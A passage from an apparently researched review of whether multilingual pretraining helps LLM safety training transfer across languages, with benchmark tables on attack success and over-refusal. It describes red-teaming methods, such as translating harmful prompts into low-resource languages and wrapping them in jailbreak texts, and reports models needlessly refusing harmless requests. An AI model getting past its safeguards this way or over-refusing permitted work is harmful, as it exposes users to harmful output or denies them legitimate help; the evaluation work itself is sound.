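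The models' internals support this explanation. In the 90/10 model, the stored representations of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.02 in the balanced model. Matching passages also produced more similar parameter changes during training (0.53 against 0.07), so training on one copy tended to teach the model something about the other. Schäfer and colleagues then trained the models on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, using one copy only. The models with imbalanced pretraining did better than the balanced ones on the same tasks in the other copy. This is the study's closest test to English-only safety training, and the result favours pretraining with a dominant language.

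### English and French

The advantage was much smaller between real languages. In the 90/10 mixture, English text raised the token efficiency of French to 1.27, but perplexity was far worse than in the balanced mixture. Longer training made the imbalanced mixture more useful for copies of English, and at 4.8 billion tokens it beat the balanced mixture in both copies. But longer training lowered French token efficiency in the 90/10 mixture to below 1. A larger model nearly doubled that efficiency, so model size may matter as much as the mixture.

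Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that English dominance made the model's internal representations of English and French more similar. Activations for translated sentences were no more similar after imbalanced training, and the parameter changes were marginally more similar in the balanced model. They suggest that models this small rely on surface features, which copies of English share but English and French do not. A bigger model that represents more of a sentence's meaning might behave more like the models trained on copies of English. For now, the evidence that a dominant language draws others towards it comes mainly from experiments with those copies.

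### Adding English without removing other languages

The first section suggested testing the effect of dominance by holding the amount of Swahili fixed and varying the amount of English. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) ran almost the same test with 30 languages in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens of non-English text plus varying amounts of English, up to 60% of the mixture (225 billion tokens in total). Loss in the other languages barely changed as the amount of English increased.

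This counts against the claim that English dominance in itself damages other languages. It also counts against a strong version of the anchor argument, under which 135 billion tokens of English should have noticeably improved the others. However, English reached only 60% of the mixture, compared with about 90% in Llama 2's, and an average over many languages could hide a decline in the smallest ones. The researchers also used the same tokenizer throughout, so the results don't include any benefit that balance might have through tokenization.

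Foroutan and colleagues also held the total at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less text in other languages. Loss in those languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. Since adding English without removing other text had made little difference, the rise probably came from the reduction in non-English text. Developers of an English-centric model could avoid it by training on more non-English text, without cutting English.

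The dominant language does not have to be English. In another experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Foroutan and colleagues gave the largest share of the training mixture to English, to Russian or to an even mix of both, and measured loss in smaller Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages. English and Russian worked about equally well when they made up no more than half of the mixture. At 60% or more, when very little text was left for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. The even mix gave the lowest loss. The Cyrillic-script group included Belarusian and Tajik, two of the languages in which Ivanova tested refusal, but Foroutan and colleagues did no safety training.

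In *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured more directly which languages help each other. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If a model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. The score is positive if the model needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

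English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, compared with 16 for French and 13 for Spanish. But the average score was negative both for pairs that share a script (−0.23) and for those that don't (−0.39). Similarly, the 50/50 mixtures of English and French had an efficiency below 1. The gap between same-script and different-script pairs fits the earlier difference in refusal rates between Tajik and Persian. The scores show that English is a good partner, but because every pair was split evenly, they don't show that it works better when it dominates.

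### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers call the competition for parameters the curse of multilinguality, a term that Foroutan and colleagues trace to work by Conneau and colleagues in 2020. In a model of fixed size, adding languages at first improves performance, especially in low-resource languages. Past some point, adding more makes the model worse both within single languages and at transferring between them.

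The curse concerns the number of languages, whereas balance concerns their shares. Balance can make it worse, because equal shares force the model to spend more of its training on every additional language. Longpre and colleagues measured the cost under equal shares and fitted the loss in a target language to this equation:

L = L₀ + A K^0.11 / N^a + B K^(−0.04) / D^b.

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. The other letters are constants, with a and b positive. The exponent 0.11 means that each additional language makes a model of a given size slightly worse. The exponent −0.04 means that the model needs slightly less text per language as the number of languages grows, which is evidence of transfer.

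To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens. Each language would then have 32% less text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would rise to about 3.8 times its previous level. The curse of multilinguality is therefore mild in each language, but covering many languages equally well still takes much more compute.

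Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse of multilinguality when they kept the natural proportions of the non-English text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. They repeated the runs using the sampling rule from the first section with α at about 0.3, which makes the shares of the other languages more even. This time English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. The rise was smaller when the original languages kept their amount of text, so taking text away from larger languages caused much of it.

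This is the most direct evidence against making the mixture as even as possible. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this result to the poor quality of the text in very small languages, which is used more often when languages are sampled evenly. *ÜberWeb* (2026), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, likewise attributes many of the reported losses in 13 languages to faults in the data that better selection can correct. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with the academic result.

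Larger models seem to lose less performance when languages are added. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that process text as images. With data per language held fixed, adding languages lowered performance on all five benchmarks, but a larger model more than recovered the loss. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of perfect multilinguality, the capacity needed to represent languages grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 200 would then need no more extra capacity than going from 50 to 100. Real training also depends on data and computing power, which the proof leaves out. Still, because these experiments used small models, they may overstate how much balance would hurt the performance of a model with hundreds of billions of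 parameters.

### Toxic text in the smaller languages

Training on more text in a language can also expose the model to more abuse and harmful material in that language, because developers filter languages unevenly. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese) and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili had no such classifier.

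Removing the same share of documents from every language does not leave the languages equally clean. If 2% of the documents in one language were toxic and 10% in another, even a perfect classifier would leave none in the first and about 5% in the second. Almost all the English text in the first stage came from a collection chosen for educational content, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted from the toxicity filter because they considered it already filtered. Igbo web pages went through neither the toxicity filter nor the selection for educational content.

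Sampling small languages more often repeats all their text, including toxic pages. In the first section's example, α = 0.5 meant going through the smallest language's text ninety times, so the model would also train on each toxic page ninety times. The toxic share of that language's text would stay the same, but the model would have many more chances to learn from the toxic pages.

It is uncertain whether toxic text in pretraining makes a finished model less safe. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) gives evidence that models acquire toxic language from pretraining, since a model trained on Wikipedia produced much less of it than the others tested. But *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model detected toxicity better when its pretraining mixture contained more toxic text, up to 25%. Touvron and colleagues also observed that models pretrained on less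 aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples in safety training. They measured toxicity in Llama 2's pretraining data only for English, where they flagged about 0.2% of documents. Unfiltered Swahili text might therefore make a base model more abusive in Swahili but also make the abuse easier to remove, provided that someone does the safety training.

A non-exhaustive search found no pretraining experiments that varied the language mixture and then measured toxic output or refusal. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports that toxicity falls as the resources of a language increase, but it compares released models that differ in much more than their language mixtures. Some of the toxicity scores may also be low simply because short outputs leave less room for toxic content. Bloomz-560m's outputs averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

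### From transfer to refusal

None of the models in these experiments had safety training, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. Low perplexity in Swahili doesn't show that a model will recognise harmful Swahili requests or refuse them. Even similar internal representations are uncertain evidence of this, because Ivanova found that the similarity of refusal directions between languages does not straightforwardly predict whether refusal carries over.

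The inference is strongest for languages that a model barely understands. A model must understand a harmful request to refuse it, and more text in such a language should improve its comprehension. Li and colleagues suggest that scarce pretraining text may also explain why English training against toxic output carried over less well to some languages. This supports adding Swahili text but gives no reason to remove English, and adding English did no measurable harm to other languages as long as the text in those languages was not reduced.

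If the safety data is only in English, having a dominant language in pretraining might even help transfer, as it did when models learned comprehension tasks in one copy of English and applied them in another. But the effect was smaller and didn't last as long in French, so it is weak evidence that an English-centric model will refuse more reliably in Swahili than a balanced one.

The comparison proposed in the first section would take little compute with small models. Foroutan and colleagues pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in about 15 hours on 88 processors. Models this small may not be capable enough for the results to apply to larger ones, but the comparison would at least measure refusal directly.

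## How released models with different language mixtures compare

Released chat models have had the safety training that the small experimental models lacked, but they differ from one another in many ways besides language mixture. The eight open models in *How I Aligned Your Model* include three versions of Apertus and one model pretrained almost entirely on English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag of ETH Zurich, who wrote the study, have a stake in the outcome because Schlag is one of the leads of the Apertus project and all three helped write the report on Apertus 1.5, the 2026 successor to Apertus.

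### How MSafeTemp works

The researchers' benchmark, MSafeTemp, starts with 200 harmful English prompts from HarmBench and 500 from WildGuardMix, both public collections. The HarmBench prompts are short and direct. Almost all the WildGuardMix prompts are adversarial, and they typically hide the request in a long role-play or research scenario.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, which makes a multilingual test hard to produce automatically. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this by having their generator, Gemma-4-31B, replace the words that make a prompt harmful with labeled blanks before translating it. For example, a HarmBench request for a message urging students to bully a classmate becomes a request for a message urging a "target group" to join in a "harmful activity" against a "victim role". The generator translates this template and then fills the blanks in the target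 language. One German version asks for a message urging football fans to harass a referee.

Each request has up to 15 harmful variants per language, made from three phrasings with five sets of fillers each. The same templates with harmless fillers provide matched prompts for measuring over-refusal. Another set uses local groups, events and institutions, which the generator draws from a short profile of each culture. The HarmBench part covers 60 languages and the WildGuard part covers 44.

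Another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judges the answers. Two of the tested models are not quite independent of the benchmark, because Gemma-4-31B wrote the prompts and GPT-OSS-20B is from the same family as the judge. The researchers warn that the GPT-OSS scores may be biased. The main results had the same direction when two judges from another family scored a sample of 5,000 answers.

### Results in English and in translation

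The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in per cent. The English template rate comes from English prompts that were blanked and refilled in the same way as the translated ones, so it is a fairer baseline than the rate for the original prompts.

| Model | HarmBench, English original | HarmBench, English template | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, over-refusal | WildGuard, English template | WildGuard, translated | WildGuard, over-refusal |
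|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 29.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
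| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45.1 |

The measured safety gap depends on the choice of baseline. On HarmBench, Llama's gap is −7.7 points measured from the original prompts and −2.7 from the English templates, while Apertus-70B's is 4.5 and 7.7, respectively. The original English rates are also uncertain because they come from only 200 requests. A measured rate of 8.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 13%, and Olmo's 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The translated averages rest on far more prompts, roughly 870 variants of each request across all languages. But these are all variants of the same 200 requests, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of harm than their number suggests.

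Olmo and Apertus-70B are the most informative pair because their mixtures are well documented and very different. On HarmBench, Olmo has the larger gap from the English template (13.5 points, compared with 7.7 for Apertus-70B), as the pretraining view predicts. But this is because Olmo is much safer in English; the two models are about equally unsafe in translation. On WildGuard, Apertus-70B has the larger gap (9.9 points, compared with 6.6 for Olmo) and is less safe than Olmo in other languages. Considered alone, the two test sets could lead to opposite conclusions about multilingual pretraining.

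Part of the difference may come from incoherent answers. On WildGuard, the researchers excluded empty replies, endless repetitions and copies of the prompt before judging. This removed about 15% of the responses from the two older Apertus models and less than 1% of Olmo's. Apertus-70B repeated itself endlessly on most Amharic prompts. The HarmBench runs had no such filter, so incoherent replies probably counted as safe there and made Apertus look somewhat safer. But the WildGuard filter doesn't remove fluent, irrelevant answers, and Olmo may give more of those in languages it handles poorly.

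### Large languages and African languages

An average over 59 languages doesn't show which languages have the most failures. The next table compares HarmBench results for seven individual languages with a great deal of text on the web (Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian) and four with very little (Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu).

| Model | Attack success, English template (%) | Attack success, seven large languages (%) | Attack success, four African languages (%) | Over-refusal, English (%) | Over-refusal, four African languages (%) |
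|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 1.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 20.9 | 0.7 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 33.0 | 3.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 36.3 | 24.3 |

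The contrast between Olmo and Apertus is the panel's best evidence for the pretraining view. Olmo gives unsafe answers more than three times as often in the African languages as in the large ones, while the rates for Apertus-70B and Apertus-8B barely differ between the groups. Both Apertus models did worse in Swahili, another African language, at 15.6% for the 70B model and 17.8% for the 8B. Olmo's rates in individual languages also fit the pretraining view. Its attack success rate was only 2.4% in French and 3.0% in Chinese, but 25.8% in Albanian and 25.1% in Bengali. French and Chinese are common enough on the web that some text in them probably slipped through Olmo's English filter.

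The first Apertus models were not equally safe across languages, though. Apertus-70B's rate was 3.7% in French, 24.0% in Hungarian, and near 20% in Croatian, Bulgarian and Polish. All of these languages have far more text on the web than Zulu, where the rate was 7.1%. The model may look safer in Zulu than it is because it doesn't understand the prompts, but a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the failures in Polish. On WildGuard, Apertus-70B was safest in English of all 44 languages, at 4.3%, while German and Spanish were both near 16%. We would expect that pattern if the model's safety examples were better or more numerous in English.

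Over-refusal also fell outside English. Apertus-70B refused 15.2% of the harmless prompts in English and almost none in Hausa or Yoruba. Olmo's over-refusal fell similarly, from 11.7% to an average of 1.1%. Both models refused harmful and harmless prompts less often as attack success rose. This would happen if both kinds of prompt had lower harmfulness scores outside English and the threshold for refusing stayed the same. The researchers measured only the models' answers, so this internal explanation is a guess. If it is right, pretraining on about 40% non-English text did not prevent the drop in scores in Apertus.

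Apertus 1.5 gives more reason to doubt that multilingual pretraining spreads safety training evenly. Compared with the first Apertus-8B, its attack success rate fell from 8.2% to 0.6% in the seven large languages but rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.8%, in the four African ones. The improvement did reach one low-resource language, Swahili, where the rate fell from 17.8% to 8.4%. The difference between language groups was similar but smaller on WildGuard, where the rate fell from 11.0% to 2.0% in the large languages and from 11.5% to 8.3% on average in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba.

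The newer model refuses more of everything in the languages where it became safer. In English it refused a third of the harmless prompts, but it refused none of them in Hausa, where its attack success was 11.1%. Its safety in the large languages was also fragile. When the researchers wrapped the localized requests in standard jailbreak texts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, its attack success was 24.6%. The other two Apertus models reached about 31%, Olmo 16.6% and Llama 10.3%. (These prompts have no English counterparts, so they measure the level of safety outside English but not the gap.)

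Llama's gap is negative because of languages like Dutch, in which it answered only 0.4% of harmful prompts unsafely but refused 27.8% of harmless ones. In English it refused 0.7% of harmless prompts. Its attack success was above its English rate in 15 of the 59 other languages, including Yoruba (16.0%) and Bengali (14.0%), so the negative gap does not mean that it is safest in the languages it knows least. Meta seems to have made the model unusually willing to answer in English, and this willingness carried over unevenly to other languages.

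### Whether a balanced mixture is sufficient

Pretraining a model on a large share of non-English text does not guarantee that it will be equally safe across languages. Apertus-70B had such a pretraining mixture and multilingual post-training, but it was less safe on the translated versions of both test sets than on the originals. Neuwinger and colleagues report that translating the prompts made both of the first Apertus models and Olmo less safe in nearly every language.

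Supporters of the pretraining view can fairly reply that Apertus is multilingual-first but far from balanced. A model with nearly equal shares of each language might do better, and no model in the panel has a mixture known to come close to that. They can also argue that a more balanced mixture narrows the gap between languages compared with other models given the same safety training, but that the gap can still be large if that training is weak. Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the original HarmBench requests even in English, where it had ample text, so its safety training may have been weak. This second argument is reasonable, but it implies that the mixture alone does not make a model safe.

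Apertus-8B and Apertus-70B share a pretraining mixture, but their safety changed in opposite directions on localized prompts. Apertus-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 10.1% on translated prompts to 12.2% on localized ones, while Apertus-70B's fell by more than half, to 6.0%. The localized set covers fewer templates, so these averages are not a matched comparison. But the researchers also compared matching prompts within each language, and localization still made Apertus-8B less safe and most of the other models safer. Knowing a language from pretraining evidently doesn't determine how a model handles harms specific to the culture.

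### Whether it is necessary

An English-centric model with equally low attack success in every language would show that balanced pretraining isn't necessary for even safety. GPT-OSS-20B looks like such a model, if its pretraining text was mostly English. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but doesn't specify a language. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), describes a "mostly English, text-only dataset". This makes the model English-centric, though "mostly" could mean 60% or 99%.

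GPT-OSS also knows some languages much better than others, as we would expect from such a mixture. OpenAI reports that the 20-billion-parameter version scored 81.2% in Spanish, 60.7% in Swahili and 50.1% in Yoruba on a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages, where guessing would score 25%. Yet its attack success rate in Yoruba on HarmBench was only 1.5%, so a model can apparently know a language rather badly and still give few unsafe answers in it.

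GPT-OSS achieves this partly by refusing often. On HarmBench, it refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts, the highest rate in the panel. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because human raters thought 19% of the prompts labeled harmless were really harmful. But even if GPT-OSS refused all of those, it still refused about 16% of the rest. Its WildGuard figure of 45.1% is less certain, because it reached its length limit while reasoning on about a quarter of the harmless prompts and never gave a final answer. GPT-OSS does not meet the earlier definition of uniform safety, which requires answering nearly all harmless requests.

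Despite its low average, the model gave at least one unsafe answer for 74.5% of the HarmBench requests, each of which was tested in roughly 870 variants. A persistent attacker who was free to switch languages and rephrase would usually have succeeded eventually. The figure was 42.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 100% for Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B.

GPT-OSS shows that a developer can make attack success low and nearly even across languages without a balanced mixture, but it doesn't show that a developer can do so while keeping the model helpful. Qwen3.5-27B comes closer to combining low attack success with helpfulness on HarmBench, with attack success of 0.4% in translation and over-refusal of 3.5%, although it refused 17.0% of the harmless WildGuard prompts.

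We can't tell from Qwen3.5 whether balanced pretraining makes safety more even across languages, because its developers have not released its pretraining data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe its predecessor, Qwen3, as one of the few earlier models trained on an unusually large number of languages. The number of languages doesn't show how much of the data was in each, so Qwen3.5 could be an example of multilingual pretraining working well, or of strong safety training compensating for a lopsided mixture.

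### Other differences between the models

The panel's eight models come from six developers and differ in many ways that could affect safety. They range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Apertus-70B was trained on almost three times as many tokens as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Llama-3.3 came out in December 2024 and several of the others in 2026, so the developers of those later models could draw on more than a year of further work on safety training.

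Safety training probably varies most between the models. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI also removed some hazardous material from the pretraining text, especially on biological weapons. If a model never learned how to make something dangerous, its attempts to explain it may be harmless in any language. Either measure could lower attack success in Yoruba even if the amount of Yoruba text stayed the same.

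Pretraining data doesn't account for all of the difference in competence between two released models, because how a model is run also affects its scores. Letting GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer raised its Yoruba exam score from 38.4% to 50.1%, with no change to its pretraining.

The two original Apertus models show how large such effects can be. Both were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of the same mixture, but they differ in size. From the English template, Apertus-8B's gap is 3.3 points on HarmBench and 4.2 on WildGuard, while Apertus-70B's is more than twice as large, at 7.7 and 9.9. The two Apertus models' gaps differ by about as much as those of Apertus-70B and Olmo, which have very different mixtures.

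Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that a model's place in the panel depends more on how its developers aligned it than on its size. Apertus-1.5-8B improves on Apertus-8B at the same size, which fits this explanation. But the panel cannot establish this, just as it cannot establish an effect of the language mixture, and comparing the two original Apertus models suggests that size matters too.

Statistical adjustment would not isolate the mixture's effect. Even if a model's gap were just a constant plus separate contributions from its mixture, size, token total, release date and safety data, there would be six unknowns. With one model from each of the six developers, an analyst could almost always find values that fit the six gaps exactly, whether or not the mixture had any effect. More released models would help only if they didn't differ in still more ways. Giving the same safety training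 to models with different mixtures removes at least one unknown, probably the most important.

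## The same safety training applied to differently pretrained models

Two teams have given the same safety training to models with different pretraining mixtures. In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach used only English data to train six models not to write abuse. In 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag trained several models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. The later experiment is closer to the comparison proposed in the first section, although its starting models had already had different safety training.

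### English-only training against toxic text

Li and colleagues gave five other models the same English DPO training as Llama 2, whose results appeared earlier, and ran the same test in 17 languages. The table gives the average chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Li and colleagues describe the pretraining mixtures in words but don't give each language's share.

| Model | Pretraining | Parameters trained | Toxic before (%) | Toxic after (%) | Relative fall (%) |
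|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | Multilingual | All | 46.8 | 3.9 | 92 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | Multilingual | All | 45.6 | 6.3 | 86 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Multilingual | Under 2% | 49.2 | 14.5 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | English-centric | Under 2% | 64.2 | 20.1 | 69 |
| Llama 2 7B | English-centric | Under 2% | 55.5 | 21.4 | 61 |
| Aya-23 8B | Multilingual | Under 2% | 56.8 | 23.2 | 59 |

The two models that improved most are multilingual, but they are also the only ones in which Li and colleagues updated every parameter. In the larger models, they trained a small set of added parameters to save memory. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways for the same number of steps, training only the added parameters left it more toxic. Among the four larger models, toxicity fell by an average of 65% in both the multilingual pair and the English-centric pair, so the pretraining mixture made no visible difference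 to the size of the improvement. These averages don't show whether the mixture affected the gap between English and the other languages.

Li and colleagues also investigated why English training worked in other languages. They studied the neurons of mGPT, individual units that respond to certain inputs and make certain next words more likely. Of the 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promoted toxic words and were active on toxic English prompts. Many of these promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. Lowering the activity of all 36 cut the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English had also made these neurons less active in every language.

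This explains how a model can apply English training to Spanish without any Spanish examples. However, the researchers did this analysis only in mGPT. To show that multilingual pretraining creates these shared neurons, they would need to find fewer of them in Llama 2, where English training also worked.

### Sentence retrieval as a predictor of transfer

The training reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues could partly predict these differences with bilingual sentence retrieval, a test of how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation.

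The test used 200 toxic prompts with translations in every language. For each Hindi prompt, for example, the researchers searched the 200 English prompts for the one whose representation in the model was most similar to the Hindi prompt's. Retrieval accuracy is the share of searches that found the correct translation, and random guessing would score 0.5%. They repeated the test at every layer of the model and averaged the results.

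Toxicity fell more in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. (A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) In mGPT, retrieval accuracy accounted for about half of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell, since 0.73² is 0.53.

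The result gives some support to the pretraining view. Of the 17 languages, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data and improved the least. But the languages that improved most were Romance and Germanic, which resemble English in grammar, vocabulary and script, so the effects of scarce text and distance from English are hard to separate. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and was still among the languages that improved least, which suggests that the amount of text matters too, though it is only one language.

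Even if retrieval accuracy determines how well English training transfers, a balanced mixture would help only if it raised that accuracy. Li and colleagues did not compare retrieval accuracy between models. The small pretraining experiments with copies of English and with French had conflicting results on whether a balanced mixture raises it, and Ivanova's results are a reason for caution about refusal in particular.

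These results still cover no low-resource languages, and they concern abusive wording, not refusal.

English data worked less well in a later, partial test. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language at a time. For Aya-Expanse-8B, training on Spanish lowered the average toxicity score from 23.1 to 12.6, while training on English raised it to 25.0. The score also rose slightly in English itself, so the result isn't evidence of poor transfer, because the English training had no benefit to transfer. (The paper's text reports a 2.34-point improvement for English, but its table lists that figure for Arabic, so one of the two is wrong.) Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to script and to each language's share of the pretraining text, but they didn't test an English-centric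 model.

Two studies from 2026 looked at refusal. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Neuwinger et al.), which covers 12 European languages, found that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, safety training on high-resource languages alone did worse on both models tested than training that included other languages. Neither result shows whether more balanced pretraining would have improved the transfer.

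### The same refusals in 44 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger and colleagues made their training data by expanding 2,000 harmful English requests from WildGuardMix into many variants in 44 languages. They built the data with the same templates as their benchmark, but kept the 500 WildGuard test requests and all of HarmBench out of training.

The researchers first ran SFT on about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1.85 million general instructions. They weighted these so that refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, answers to harmless requests 16% and general instructions the rest. They then ran DPO on answers each model wrote itself. For Apertus, 91% of the DPO pairs favoured a helpful answer over a needless refusal, because after SFT the model gave few unsafe answers to learn from.

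They applied this training to the released chat versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The models are close in size, but about 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is non-English, compared with 8% of Llama's and almost none of Olmo's. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in English, then the average over all languages, with the gap in brackets.

| Test set and model | Released chat model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
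|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Apertus | 5.5, 10.3 (4.8) | 2.4, 3.0 (0.6) | 0.9, 1.4 (0.5) |
| HarmBench, Llama | 9.9, 15.9 (6.0) | 0.7, 1.7 (1.0) | 0.2, 2.0 (1.8) |
| HarmBench, Olmo | 1.3, 21.5 (20.2) | 1.5, 4.3 (2.8) | 0.3, 2.9 (2.6) |
| WildGuard, Apertus | 5.0, 10.5 (5.5) | 4.1, 2.3 (−1.8) | 0.6, 0.5 (−0.1) |
| WildGuard, Llama | 10.7, 10.5 (−0.2) | 0.2, 0.7 (0.5) | 0.2, 0.8 (0.6) |
| WildGuard, Olmo | 2.2, 15.1 (12.9) | 0.9, 1.5 (0.6) | 0.1, 0.8 (0.7) |

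The all-language averages include English, so the gaps are about 2% smaller than they would be without it. Some starting rates also differ from those in the panel of released models, probably because these averages leave out answers the judge couldn't score.

On HarmBench, SFT closed more than four fifths of the gap in every model. It cut Olmo's gap by 17.4 points, and afterwards the three models' gaps differed by only 2.2 points. If unsafe answers were the only concern, the safety data would clearly matter more than the pretraining mixture, and the rival view would be right.

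The remaining HarmBench gaps are still in the order that the pretraining view predicts, with Apertus lowest and Olmo highest. This is weak evidence, since three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The 0.4-point difference between Apertus's and Llama's gaps after SFT is also well within the margin of error, since Apertus's English rate alone could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.6%.

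After DPO, Llama's gap is 1.3 points wider than Apertus's, though both models give very few unsafe answers. If the gap were measured as a ratio, Llama would look as uneven as Olmo (about 10 for each, against 1.6 for Apertus). But Llama's rate of unsafe answers in English is 0.2%, so a handful of answers could change its ratio considerably.

### From unsafe answers to needless refusals

Olmo's results are less favourable on over-refusal. The next table has the same format, and a positive gap means the model refuses more harmless requests on average than it does in English.

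| Test set and model | Released chat model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Apertus | 20.8, 10.3 (−10.5) | 10.2, 13.4 (3.2) | 6.2, 6.3 (0.1) |
| HarmBench, Llama | 6.4, 4.5 (−1.9) | 6.4, 14.1 (7.7) | 5.8, 5.3 (−0.5) |
| HarmBench, Olmo | 10.3, 2.7 (−7.6) | 10.3, 28.4 (18.1) | 10.1, 19.8 (9.7) |
| WildGuard, Apertus | 34.1, 12.5 (−21.6) | 9.3, 14.2 (4.9) | 7.0, 8.0 (1.0) |
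| WildGuard, Llama | 8.9, 7.4 (−1.5) | 5.9, 6.8 (0.9) | 3.0, 2.6 (−0.4) |
| WildGuard, Olmo | 12.9, 3.1 (−9.8) | 6.0, 20.2 (14.2) | 8.9, 13.7 (4.8) |

On the HarmBench templates, SFT made all three models refuse more harmless requests outside English. DPO then reversed most of the increase in Llama and lowered Apertus's rate below its starting point. After DPO, Olmo still refused about a fifth of harmless non-English requests, up from 2.7% before training, while its over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%.

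Olmo's unevenness therefore seems to have moved from unsafe answers to needless refusals. Its all-language attack success and over-refusal rates on HarmBench add up to 24.2 before training and 22.7 after. For Apertus the sum falls from 20.6 to 7.7, and for Llama from 20.4 to 7.3.

A simple model of refusal helps to show what this could mean. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests each have harmfulness scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the model refuses any request above a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

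d′ = z(1 − a) + z(1 − o),

where a is the attack success rate, o is the over-refusal rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold trades unsafe answers for needless refusals and leaves d′ unchanged. A higher d′ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better. The table gives d′ for the all-language rates before training and after DPO.

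| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | WildGuard, before | WildGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
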